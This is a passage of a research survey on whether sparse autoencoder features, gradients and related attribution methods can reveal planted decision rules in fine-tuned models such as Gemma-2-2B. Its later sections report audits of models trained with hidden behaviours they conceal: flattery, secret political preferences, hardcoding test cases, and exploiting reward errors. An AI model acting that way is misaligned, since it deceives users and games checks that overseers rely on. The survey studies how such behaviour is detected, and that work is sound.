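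They take this as weak evidence that the features are the limiting factor, since many have no simple meaning to describe. But the scores mostly measure how well a description lets a language model predict when the feature activates. For one feature, a human expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. This description scored 55 percent on one test, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5 percent. By Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, the human descriptions were better. So the experts' low scores may be due to a poor scoring method rather than poor features.

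### Easy to describe, useful to change

Choosing an SAE whose features are easier to describe might avoid the problem. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related question: whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how accurately a language model could use the descriptions to predict which passages activate a feature. To score steering, they had another language model judge whether the text contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and remained fluent.

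The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For Gemma-2-2B alone, the correlation was 0.218 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.098). Selecting only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word improved steering, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero.

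These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-described feature is more useful than a poorly described one in the same SAE. Steering is also a different task from finding fields. A feature could identify the condition field correctly and still be bad for steering because amplifying it makes the text less fluent. The study is a reason to test whether the features find relevant fields rather than rely on interpretability scores alone.

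### Leaving the descriptions out

The direct way to settle the question is to take models with planted rules and calculate field scores from the features without their descriptions. Two of the methods described earlier for linking features to fields can do this.

The first is to score each field by the attributed features that are active on its tokens. This can only work in fairly early layers. After the last layer, nothing at earlier tokens can affect the answer, so all the attribution is at the last token. Even before that, as in the climate example, a feature's position may be a poor guide to its source. In *Analyzing the Nonlocality of Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Qi used gradients to measure how widely each feature's dependence on the input tokens was spread in Pythia-70M, and found that it was wider in deeper layers. Individual features were still more local than the whole reconstructed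 vector, which is mildly encouraging for this approach.

The second route, passing the feature scores back to the input tokens, avoids both problems.

Both tests need a control without an SAE. The feature attributions at a token add up to nearly the gradient times the activation, so a high AUC could come entirely from the gradient. To test the features themselves, one could keep only the top 20 per layer, as in Pando, and compare them with the top 20 neurons or 20 random directions.

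One could also keep Pando's method and replace only the labels. This would mean running the original Gemma model on a few hundred random cars, recording each feature's activation, and assigning the feature to the field whose value best predicts that activation. If a feature's activation is about 2.0 for used cars and 0.5 for new ones, regardless of the other fields, it would be assigned to the condition field, even if its description mentions art. Features that depend on several fields could be divided between them. The test would use no answers from the audited model, and it would measure how much of the failure comes from the text labels.

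Zhong and colleagues have publicly released the necessary models, along with their planted rules and the measured effect of each field. Repeating the AUC analysis on ten cars for each of 80 models would take only 800 forward and backward passes, plus the computation needed to encode the features.

The public code may already contain part of such a test, because its list of tools includes "sae_token", described as "SAE token-level features". Neither the paper nor the web version by Zhong and colleagues reports a result for it, and the command for reproducing the AUC table doesn't include it. The clinical study described earlier passed feature scores back to tokens, but its model had no planted rule to check them against.

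If scores without descriptions reached AUCs close to the plain gradient's 0.85, the descriptions would be the main cause of Pando's result. If those scores stayed near 0.5 while the control without an SAE did well, the features would be losing the information about fields. If the scores and the control did equally well, the features would preserve that information, but an auditor who only wanted to know which fields mattered would still have no reason to use them.

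## Whether first-order scores predict what an intervention does

Feature attributions and graph edges are both computed from derivatives taken on the original prompt. But to say that the car's condition mattered is to say that the model would have behaved differently if the prompt had described the car as new instead of used. A derivative predicts the effect of a small change, and neither removing a feature nor replacing a field's value is a small change.

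In the experiments described earlier, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient nearly always correctly predicted the direction of a single feature's effect. First-order scores are less reliable when a change passes through another layer of features, or when many parts of the model change together.

### Features that swap places

Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 gives four features encoder scores of 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.5. It keeps the first two features, and the third misses the cutoff by only 0.1.

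*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* defines a feature's *margin* as the distance its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before the selection changes:

margin of a kept feature = its score − the highest score among the dropped features

margin of a dropped feature = its score − the lowest score among the kept features

If the score being subtracted is negative, zero is subtracted instead. Suppose removing a feature in an earlier layer lowers the first two scores by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1.

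| Feature | Score before | Margin | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No score changed by more than 0.1, but two activations changed by 1.2. The last column includes only the features that were active before the change, so it shows what an attribution graph predicts. The length of the prediction's error divided by the length of the true change is 0.96, and predicting no change would give 1.

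The paper's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of dropped features, and then selects the top k again. In this example it predicts every activation correctly. In a real model it can still be wrong, because the predicted score changes are first-order estimates.

The study tested both methods on public SAEs for three small Pythia models. It zeroed one active feature at a time and measured the activations in the SAE one layer later. The second column of the table shows how often this changed which features were active. For the cases where it did, the third column shows how much of the squared change in activations came from features that became active or inactive. The last two columns give the median relative error.

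| SAEs and layers | Selection changed (%) | Share from entering and leaving (%) | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | 74 | 84 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 84 | 77 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | 89 | 75 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | 88 | 80 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | 89 | 73 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
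| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | 69 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

ReLU dictionaries behave differently from TopK ones because a feature that crosses zero starts from an activation of zero. Features still switch on and off often, but this switching adds little to the total change, and the usual graph is already fairly accurate. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in their training, so the size of the contrast may not be typical, but its direction follows from the two selection rules.

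JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, has jumps too. If a feature's threshold is 1.5 and its score rises from 1.4 to 1.6, its activation goes from 0 to 1.6. Unlike in TopK, this doesn't set another feature's activation to zero. The study extends the definition of the margin to JumpReLU but includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such jumps occur in Gemma-2-2B.

The errors shrink when the intervention is small. Lowering a feature's activation by 10 percent changed the selection in only 19 to 25 percent of cases, and the usual graph's median error was at most 0.02 on the TopK pairs. With large interventions, selecting again stops helping. Zeroing all 16 active features at a token in Pythia-70M gave the margin graph an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the usual graph's 0.631. Replacing "Used" with "New" probably changes many of the features at that token, so it may be closer to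 this case than to removing one feature.

Rerunning the model's next layer gives the exact activations, and on a graphics processor it was also faster than the margin graph for the numbers of interventions the study timed. The 48 interventions at one token took 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning the layer and 10.3 milliseconds with the margin graph.

### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

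The study tested whether a graph that predicts feature activations more accurately also predicts the model's answer more accurately, using subject–verb agreement, where Pythia-70M should give the higher logit to the verb form that matches the subject. It removed a feature at layer 3, wrote each graph's predicted activations into layer 4 and ran the rest of the model. It then compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the change that removing the feature actually caused.

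Over 4,893 interventions, the average error in predicting the output was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph was worse than assuming the intervention had no effect, even though it was much better than the usual graph at predicting features.

The reason is that a feature can leave the selection while the model keeps most of the information it carried. Suppose the four features in the example have decoder directions d₁ to d₄ at right angles, and each score is the exact amount of that direction in the activation vector. The vector is then

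before: 3.0d₁ + 1.2d₂ + 1.1d₃ − 0.5d₄

after: 2.9d₁ + 1.1d₂ + 1.2d₃ − 0.5d₄

Before the change, the SAE reconstructs the first two terms and leaves 1.1d₃ − 0.5d₄ as its error. The test wrote in the new feature activations but kept this old error, which gives

margin graph: 2.9d₁ + 1.2d₃ + (1.1d₃ − 0.5d₄) = 2.9d₁ + 2.3d₃ − 0.5d₄

usual graph: 2.9d₁ + 1.1d₂ + (1.1d₃ − 0.5d₄)

The margin graph's version includes d₃ twice and omits d₂, although its feature activations are exactly right. The usual graph's version has two wrong activations, but its vector is only 0.1d₃ away from the true one. In the real model, the error changes when the selection does, gaining the 1.1d₂ that the SAE has dropped and losing the 1.1d₃ that the SAE has picked up.

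The measurements fit this explanation. On the public TopK pairs, the features that entered or left would, on their own, have moved the activation vector 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as it moved (comparing medians). The change in the SAE's error cancelled the excess. For the ReLU pair the ratio was 0.045, so there was little to cancel. The output test covered one task and one pair of TopK dictionaries, so its result may not hold for others.

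This also affects comparisons of a feature's activation on two prompts. If the prompts differ only in whether the car is used or new, and feature 2 drops from 1.2 to 0, the comparison shows a fall of 1.2, even though the amount of d₂ in the model's activations fell by only 0.1. The totals are correct if one also scores the change in the error, but the list of features is misleading about what changed.

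### What the dictionary leaves out

The earlier sections treated the reconstruction error as influence with no known source. The margin study shows that it can also make predictions over several layers inaccurate. One experiment used features at layer 3 to predict features at layer 5. When the prediction passed through the features at layer 4, its error was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even with the exact activations at layer 4, the error was 0.996. A derivative taken directly through both layers, without decoding any features in between, had an error of only 0.053 once the study reselected the features at layer 5.

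The feature-to-feature steps lost most of the signal because the change in layer 4's error never reached layer 5. This experiment used SAEs that replace the whole residual stream. Attribution graphs built from transcoders should lose less, because transcoders replace only the MLPs and let the rest of the residual stream pass through. But the error nodes in these graphs have no incoming edges either, so a field gets no credit for influence it has by changing those errors.

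### Learning scores from interventions

Instead of predicting interventions from one derivative, one can carry out many interventions and learn the scores from the results. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this with pairs of prompts that have different answers. At each training step, they choose at random how many components of the model to keep, and call this number k. Each component i has a learned score sᵢ, which determines its weight:

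αᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ + c)), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k

They then replace the component's value with a mixture:

αᵢ × (its value in the current run) + (1 − αᵢ) × (its value on the other prompt)

Training adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because k varies, the result is a ranking in which each larger set of components contains the smaller ones.

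Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are a version of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and scale. Comparing the full method with integrated gradients therefore shows how much one gains by continuing to intervene and correct the scores.

For SAE features, they made this comparison only on Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Scope dictionaries for the MLP outputs. They scored every feature at every token, and gave the SAE's error a score of its own. The eight tasks covered subject–verb agreement and arithmetic, including sums with hours and months. To evaluate a ranking, they kept the top components, gave the rest their values from the other prompt, and measured two things:

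- **Retained logit difference** is the area under the curve of how much of the original logit difference remains as more components stay in place.
- **Compactness** is how often the model still prefers the original answer, averaged so that small sets count more.

The learned masks had the highest retained logit difference of all the methods on SAE features, single neurons and larger components. On compactness, they were sometimes better than integrated gradients and sometimes slightly worse, depending on the type of component. They also needed some tuning. With the default settings of Adam, a standard training algorithm, they did worse on SAE features and neurons than with plain gradient descent.

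The results for whole attention heads and MLP blocks give a better idea of the sizes involved. They are averages over twelve combinations of task and model, three of which use Gemma-2-2B. AttnLRP is related to RelP but also passes relevance through the attention weights.

| Method | Retained logit difference | Gemma-2-2B only | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
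| RelP, attention fixed | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| RelP, gradient through attention | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Changing one component at a time | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| Learned masks | 2.06 | 2.07 | 0.48 |

On several tasks, the plain gradient did no better on the first measure than a random ranking, which gets about 0.25. A single derivative can therefore be a very poor guide to which components the model needs. The gradient disagreed with the learned masks mainly about MLP blocks, not attention heads, so it may be unreliable for these SAE features, which come from MLP outputs.

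The advantage of learned masks over integrated gradients is less clear. The masks score much higher on the first measure, but they were trained to keep the logit difference high, which is what it measures. A set of components can also score above 1 by leaving out parts of the model that lower the logit difference. On compactness, which depends only on whether the model's answer stays the same, integrated gradients come within 0.01 of the learned masks. Most of the improvement over the plain gradient therefore comes from taking derivatives at several points.

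The fourth row measures the exact effect of changing each component alone, but it still gives a worse ranking than integrated gradients. The effect of changing one component may depend on what happens to the others, for example when two components do the same job and either is enough.

The number of features with a noticeable attribution can also mislead. Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, a standard one and one trained to withstand small disturbances of its input. On a task about naming the right person, the robust version had 26 percent fewer active features at the important tokens. But recovering 70 percent of its behaviour by patching took 1,000 connections between components, compared with 512 for the standard version. Recovering 90 percent still took 1,000 for the robust version, but 4,000 for the standard one.

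### Attention that changes with the field

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as constants. Suppose the last token attends strongly to the price only if the car is used. The attention weight on the price is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is 3 for a used car and −3 for a new one, and the price adds 2 to the logit difference for each unit of attention. Changing Used to New lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.05, so the logit difference falls by 1.81. An attribution graph computed on the used-car prompt predicts no change, because it holds the weight at 0.95.

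Letting the gradient pass through attention does not help much. At s = 3 the weight has almost levelled off, with a derivative of only 0.045. Multiplying this by the change of −6 in s, and by 2, gives a predicted fall of 0.54, less than a third of the true effect.

In a comparison by Arora and colleagues, the model's task was to name the recipient of an object. Passing the gradient through attention raised RelP's retained logit difference from 0.64 to 1.57 on Gemma-2-2B but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 on Llama-3.1-8B. AttnLRP, which uses different backward rules, did well on both models, scoring 1.46 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.88 on Llama-3.1-8B. In the film-review test described earlier, however, holding attention fixed gave better scores, so either choice needs to be checked.

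The margin study also recomputed the attention weights exactly after each intervention. For layers 3 to 4 of Pythia-70M, this lowered the margin graph's error from 0.121 to 0.072. When the study kept the original selection of features, recomputing attention lowered the error only from 0.739 to 0.731, so the selection mattered far more than attention in that experiment. But the study changed one token and measured the features at the same token, with the information from earlier tokens fixed. A field's influence has to travel from its own tokens to the end of the prompt, and attention probably matters more in that case.

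### Checking a field by changing it

A field's total can be nearly right even if the edges between features are wrong. Suppose features 2 and 3 both respond to the condition and raise the logit difference by the same amount per unit. If a graph attributes the condition's effect to feature 2 when it now passes through feature 3, the path is wrong, but the condition's total can still be nearly right. A total that counts only the selected features depends on which ones were selected, whereas a gradient at the input does not, because it passes through the whole activation vector.

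But even the gradient at the input can miss a field's effect where the logit difference has levelled off, as in the fuel-economy example. To check, one has to change the field in the prompt and rerun the model, so that the selection, the errors and the attention can all respond. For a field with two values, the dot-product score predicts the change in Δ, so one can compare it directly with the measured change. A score based on the length of the gradient has no sign, so one should compare it with the average size of the change over several redraws.

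Changing one field at a time has the same weakness as changing one component at a time. If the rule is "yes if the car is used or costs less than $20,000", a used car at $15,000 still gets a yes when either field changes alone, and gets a no only when both change. To catch such cases, one can take two cars with different answers and swap every combination of their fields. With ten fields, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts for each pair of cars, which is manageable for a model with two billion parameters.

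Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the scores with the effect of changing a field on each car. For the 800 prompts in their AUC analysis, redrawing each of the ten fields once would take 8,000 more runs. The results would show whether RelP's high scores on cars whose answer doesn't depend on the field reflect real changes in the logit difference. They would also show whether the SAE scores, which fail to predict the fields in the rule, also fail to predict the effect on individual cars.

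## Whether the negative result carries over to other dictionaries, models and prompts

Every SAE score in Pando comes from applying Gemma Scope's dictionaries to a two-billion-parameter model, with prompts that state each field outright. Other dictionaries, models or prompts might have given a better result. The dictionaries are the most obvious thing to change, because they were made for a different version of the model.

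### Dictionaries from before the fine-tuning

Google trained Gemma Scope's SAEs and transcoders on the pretrained Gemma-2-2B. Zhong and colleagues used them on models that had since undergone Google's instruction tuning and the fine-tuning that planted the rule. An SAE can represent an activation vector only with the directions in its dictionary, so if the planted rule uses a new direction, the SAE has no feature for it.

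The fine-tuning could have created such directions. The adapters on the query matrices only move information that the original model could already write, but those on the value matrices change what each attention head writes. Because their rank is 8, they can change a head's output in at most eight dimensions for a given attention pattern, but one dimension is enough to encode a yes-or-no decision.

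Suppose fine-tuning adds 2n to the activation vector at the last token whenever the car is used, where n is a new direction of length one. The gradient of Δ along n is 0.9, so this adds 1.8 to Δ. Suppose also that n consists of a familiar decoder direction d and a direction m, at right angles to d, that no feature covers:

n = 0.6d + 0.8m

The SAE assigns 1.2d to the existing feature and leaves 1.6m in its error. If the gradient is 0.1 along d and 1.05 along m, the feature gets an attribution of 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 and the error gets 1.6 × 1.05 = 1.68. A gradient at the input includes both parts, but a list of features omits the error, which accounts for 93 percent of the effect. The other 7 percent goes to a feature whose description reflects its role in the original model and may have nothing to do with cars.

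This would explain the strange descriptions at the top of the list for the used BMW, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how much of Δ the SAE errors account for. That share would be easy to calculate, since the error's score is g · ε. If it were much larger in the fine-tuned models than in the instruction-tuned model they started from, that would be good evidence of a mismatch.

### Why the team kept the old dictionaries

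Cost was the main reason. Training an SAE for each of the 26 layers of 720 models would mean 18,720 SAEs.

The team also worried that an SAE would leak extra examples to the auditor. An SAE needs activations from car prompts to learn a direction for the rule, and those activations contain the model's answers to far more than ten cars. If a feature activates on used cars that get a yes, its description could reveal the rule. An auditor with that SAE would have an unfair advantage over one with ten labelled cars. Training the SAE on general text avoids the leak, but text that never asks about a car may not activate the new direction.

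The leak matters most when GPT-5.1 has to predict answers, and less for the AUC test, which involves no predictions. One could account for the leak by giving the black-box baseline as many labelled cars as the SAE saw in training.

Adapting an existing SAE takes much less compute than training a new one. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) also trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions, but only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes a model worse at predicting text, and this change reduced the damage by 20 to 50 percent. Small adapters gave similar gains, and combining the two methods gave no further improvement, which suggests that both correct the same error.

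Karvonen's result is about improving SAEs in general and doesn't show how much adapting an SAE helps after the model has changed. It does suggest that adapting one layer's SAE to each of the 80 car models in the AUC analysis would take about two billion tokens in total, which is feasible for a model of this size.

### How well dictionaries transfer

Studies of other changes to a model suggest that SAEs usually still work fairly well afterwards. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked words, with SAEs trained on its instruction-tuned version. When inserted into the instruction-tuned model, the two kinds of SAE affected its predictions almost equally at five of the six depths tested, all but the deepest. This suggests that the first of the two rounds of training in Pando did little harm to the SAEs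 in most layers. The same may not be true of the deepest layers, which are close to the answer, where a planted rule would have its final effect.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests official Gemma Scope SAEs on pruned models, in which some weights have been set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda, another pruning method, also takes into account the size of each weight's inputs. The table shows the fraction of the variance in activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct and the average number of active features.

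| Model | Weights removed | Variance unexplained | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 |

The SAE for Gemma 2 failed to explain about a quarter of the variance even in the unmodified model, and careful pruning barely increased that share. So an SAE seems unlikely to fail completely after a small change to two attention matrices per layer. However, the comparison is limited because pruning is meant to preserve what a model does, whereas planting a rule adds new behavior.

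Average reconstruction is also a poor test for a single decision. If the rule's new direction accounts for 1 percent of the variance, an SAE could miss it completely and its unexplained variance would rise only from about 0.27 to 0.28. Yet missing it could remove nearly all of the rule's effect from the feature scores.

The newer dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left only about 1 percent of the variance unexplained, with far fewer active features. The two rows for unmodified models aren't directly comparable, since a few very strong directions can dominate the variance in one model but not in another. Still, Gemma 3 would be a natural choice for repeating the field test. The pruning study measured reconstruction and didn't score input fields.

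### Mixing general text into the fine-tuning

Zhong and colleagues made a partial check by trying to keep the model closer to the dictionary, rather than adapting the dictionary to the model. They mixed one general example into the fine-tuning data for every four about cars. The general examples came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, or from Dolci, a set of instructions and responses. Training converged slowly at depth 4, so the comparison covers 60 models per column with depths from 1 to 3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

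| Tool | Cars only | With Dolci | With FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 87.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Gradient | 82.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Logit lens | 80.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| SAE gradient | 80.8 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
| No tool | 80.3 | 83.0 | 78.4 |

Compared with the agent that had no tool, the SAE agent was 0.5 points more accurate with cars only, 0.5 points less accurate with Dolci and 1.7 points more accurate with FineWeb. These differences could easily be due to chance.

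The check doesn't show how a retrained dictionary would perform. General text may help the model keep its old features, but the dictionary still has no feature for any direction that fine-tuning created for the new planted rule.

Mixing in chat data may not even keep the model close to the original. Wang and colleagues advise against doing it arbitrarily. In a set of OLMo models with harmless quirks, the ones trained on both demonstrations and chat data lost chat quality, and their reasoning became easier to tell from the original model's.

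They recommend moving the fine-tuned model part of the way back instead. For an adapter, this means multiplying its update by a number q between 0 and 1, so that the weights become W + qBA. The same method could test for a mismatch in Pando, by lowering q as far as possible while the model still follows its rule and calculating the SAE scores at each step. If the scores separated relevant fields from irrelevant ones better as the model moved closer to the one the dictionary was trained on, the mismatch would be part of the problem.

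### Other scenarios and wordings

Zhong and colleagues' main accuracy results show much the same pattern for choosing films and judging policy violations as they do for cars. They also trained car models on two other prompt formats: a single fixed sentence, used in both training and testing, and a list such as "Brand: BMW / Year: 2020". The table gives accuracy for models without explanation training.

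| Prompts | RelP | SAE gradient | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, varied wording | 80.6 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| Films, varied wording | 77.0 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Policy violations, varied wording | 81.4 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Cars, fixed sentence | 76.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Cars, list | 76.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 |

The SAE agent stays within 1.3 points of the agent with no tool in every check, so SAE features consistently show no clear benefit. The lead of RelP, which uses gradients, varies more, from 2.2 points with the fixed sentence to 6.2 with varied car descriptions.

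But in all five rows, every field has a name and a value, and the value has its own place in the text. The checks change the subject and the words around the values, but the prompt always states the values. The AUC analysis also covers only the car models trained on varied wording.

### Facts that are implied

A real advertisement might only imply that a car is used, by saying that the previous owner kept it in a garage and drove it only in summer. A gradient at the input could show that "previous", "owner" and "garage" affected the answer, but someone would have to decide which words belong to the condition field, and some of them might also suggest low mileage or a high price. Adding up the scores of a field's tokens works in Pando because nobody has to decide which tokens belong to the field.

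Features should be most useful here, as in the gender experiment by Marks and colleagues. If a feature for second-hand goods responds to all of these clues, their combined effect can be read from that one feature. The clinical study and the paragraph test also used longer text, but neither had a known decision rule to check the scores against. Zhong and colleagues suggest testing rules that require latent features, to see whether gradients still have an advantage.

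Spread-out facts also cause trouble for black-box methods. Suppose an advertisement mentions both a previous owner and some old scratches, and the model's probability of answering yes is 0.99 with both clues, 0.98 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither. Removing one clue at a time lowers the probability by only 0.01, so neither seems to matter. *Shapley values* avoid this by averaging each clue's effect over the orders in which the clues could be added. Whichever clue comes first adds 0.93 and the second adds 0.01, so each gets an average of 0.47.

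*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested such methods on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The tests included 86 cases with planted triggers, and some cases combined two triggers by "and" or "or". KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting many subsets of the words and fitting a weighted linear model to the results. It took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input with 512 subsets.

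For "or" rules, KernelSHAP identified 57 to 82 percent of the interacting pairs when applied to probabilities, and 89 to 100 percent when applied to log-odds, which for a yes/no model are the logit difference. Probabilities level off near 1, so they barely change as the model's preference gets stronger. Delaunay compared only black-box methods, so the results don't show whether SAE features would do better, but they mean that removing one word at a time is too weak a baseline for such a comparison.

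### Facts that go together

Fields in Pando vary independently, but older real cars are usually cheaper. If a model's answers on ten real cars fit both "under $20,000" and "older than 2010", they may not show which rule it follows. Gradients could help more there than they do in Pando, because a model that ignores the price should have a small gradient on the price field even if price predicts its answers.

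Correlated facts are harder for SAEs to separate, and an SAE may merge age and a low price into one feature. That feature's attribution can be correct without showing which of the two the model used. Training on correlated data may also lead the model to use both fields, in which case neither field alone is the right answer.

Gradients may not perform best on other kinds of data either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on synthetic and real tabular data and found that none did best in every setting.

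### Hidden behaviours in a larger model

The most extensive test of SAEs on a larger model is about finding hidden behaviours, not input fields. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

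The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

SAE features did help in one case, where some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when asked about particular laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance. Two black-box tools reached 15 of 16.

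In another case, the features were relevant but the agent didn't use them. A model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases had an active feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The gap can't explain the SAE scores in Pando's AUC analysis, because no agent had to read them.

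AuditBench did not match black-box access across tools. The SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the best black-box tools could generate up to 100 new prompts at a time, guided by a hint from the agent. Comparing the SAE tool with ordinary chat is fairer, because the agent could also chat when it had the SAE tool. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting the number of black-box queries, which makes it hard to tell what internal access adds.

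One behaviour does resemble a decision based on a field, in this case the user's employer. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped to find this. A tool that made the model write the user's messages found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model produced users who claimed to work there. The 50 fixed prompts probably contained no such user, so the SAE was unlikely to show a relevant feature.

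The SAE tool also ranked features by activation rather than attribution, and Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE trained on the unmodified Llama. AuditBench therefore shares two possible weaknesses with Pando, where most feature lists ignore a feature's effect on the answer and all the dictionaries predate the fine-tuning.

Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit gave a more favourable impression of SAEs, but it provides little evidence about whether they can rank the fields of a single prompt. Four teams of people investigated a model that had secretly learned to exploit errors in its reward, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. The number of successful teams doesn't measure how much SAEs helped, and the same people can't repeat the audit without SAEs once they know the answer. The objective also applied across many conversations, not just to one prompt.

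### Simple baselines on another task

SAEs have also compared poorly with simpler methods for steering. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models, including Gemma-2-2B, write about ten topics such as coffee, chess and New York. They used 210 open-ended prompts and compared SAEs with the logit lens, probes, steering vectors and asking for the topic in the prompt.

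Bhalla and colleagues steered with an SAE by setting the chosen feature's activation to a multiple of the strongest activation present and decoding the result. With the logit lens, they raised the score of the topic's word and converted the scores back into an activation vector. The logit lens was generally the best at bringing the topic into the text. They attribute the SAEs' weaker results partly to errors in the feature descriptions. Changing the activations also tended to make the text less coherent than asking for the topic in the prompt did.

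This is weak evidence about field scores, because the logit lens beat SAEs here but was just as uninformative as they were about relevant fields in Pando. The recurring problem with feature descriptions applies more directly, because both tasks require someone to choose features by their labels.

### An easy test for gradients, a hard one for a fixed dictionary

Zhong and colleagues treat the failure of SAEs in such a simple setting as a bad sign for harder ones. Defenders of SAEs can argue that Pando is easy for gradient-based methods and unusually hard for a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning.

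The defenders are right about gradients, and RelP's lead may well shrink when the prompt implies facts instead of stating them. But this doesn't explain why SAE features did no better than the ten cars and their answers alone. Separate tokens don't make features harder to use, and would even help anyone scoring features by position. Defenders therefore have to attribute the failure to the dictionary or the descriptions.

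The dictionary is a plausible cause of the negative result, but the evidence for this is indirect. SAEs seem to transfer well on average, except perhaps in the deepest layers, and no study has measured how much of a planted rule's effect they miss. Features for the fields are still active in the fine-tuned models, so the dictionary still represents the fields, but it may not capture how the model gets from a field to the answer.

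What the result means in practice depends on where the auditor's SAE comes from. Someone who applies a public SAE to a fine-tuned model is in almost the same position as GPT-5.1 in Pando, and can expect little help from lists of described features. A developer can train an SAE on the final model, but Pando doesn't test that case. The gender experiment, where features did reveal what a classifier was using, is closer to it because the classifier was built on an unchanged Pythia-70M, so the SAEs matched the model.
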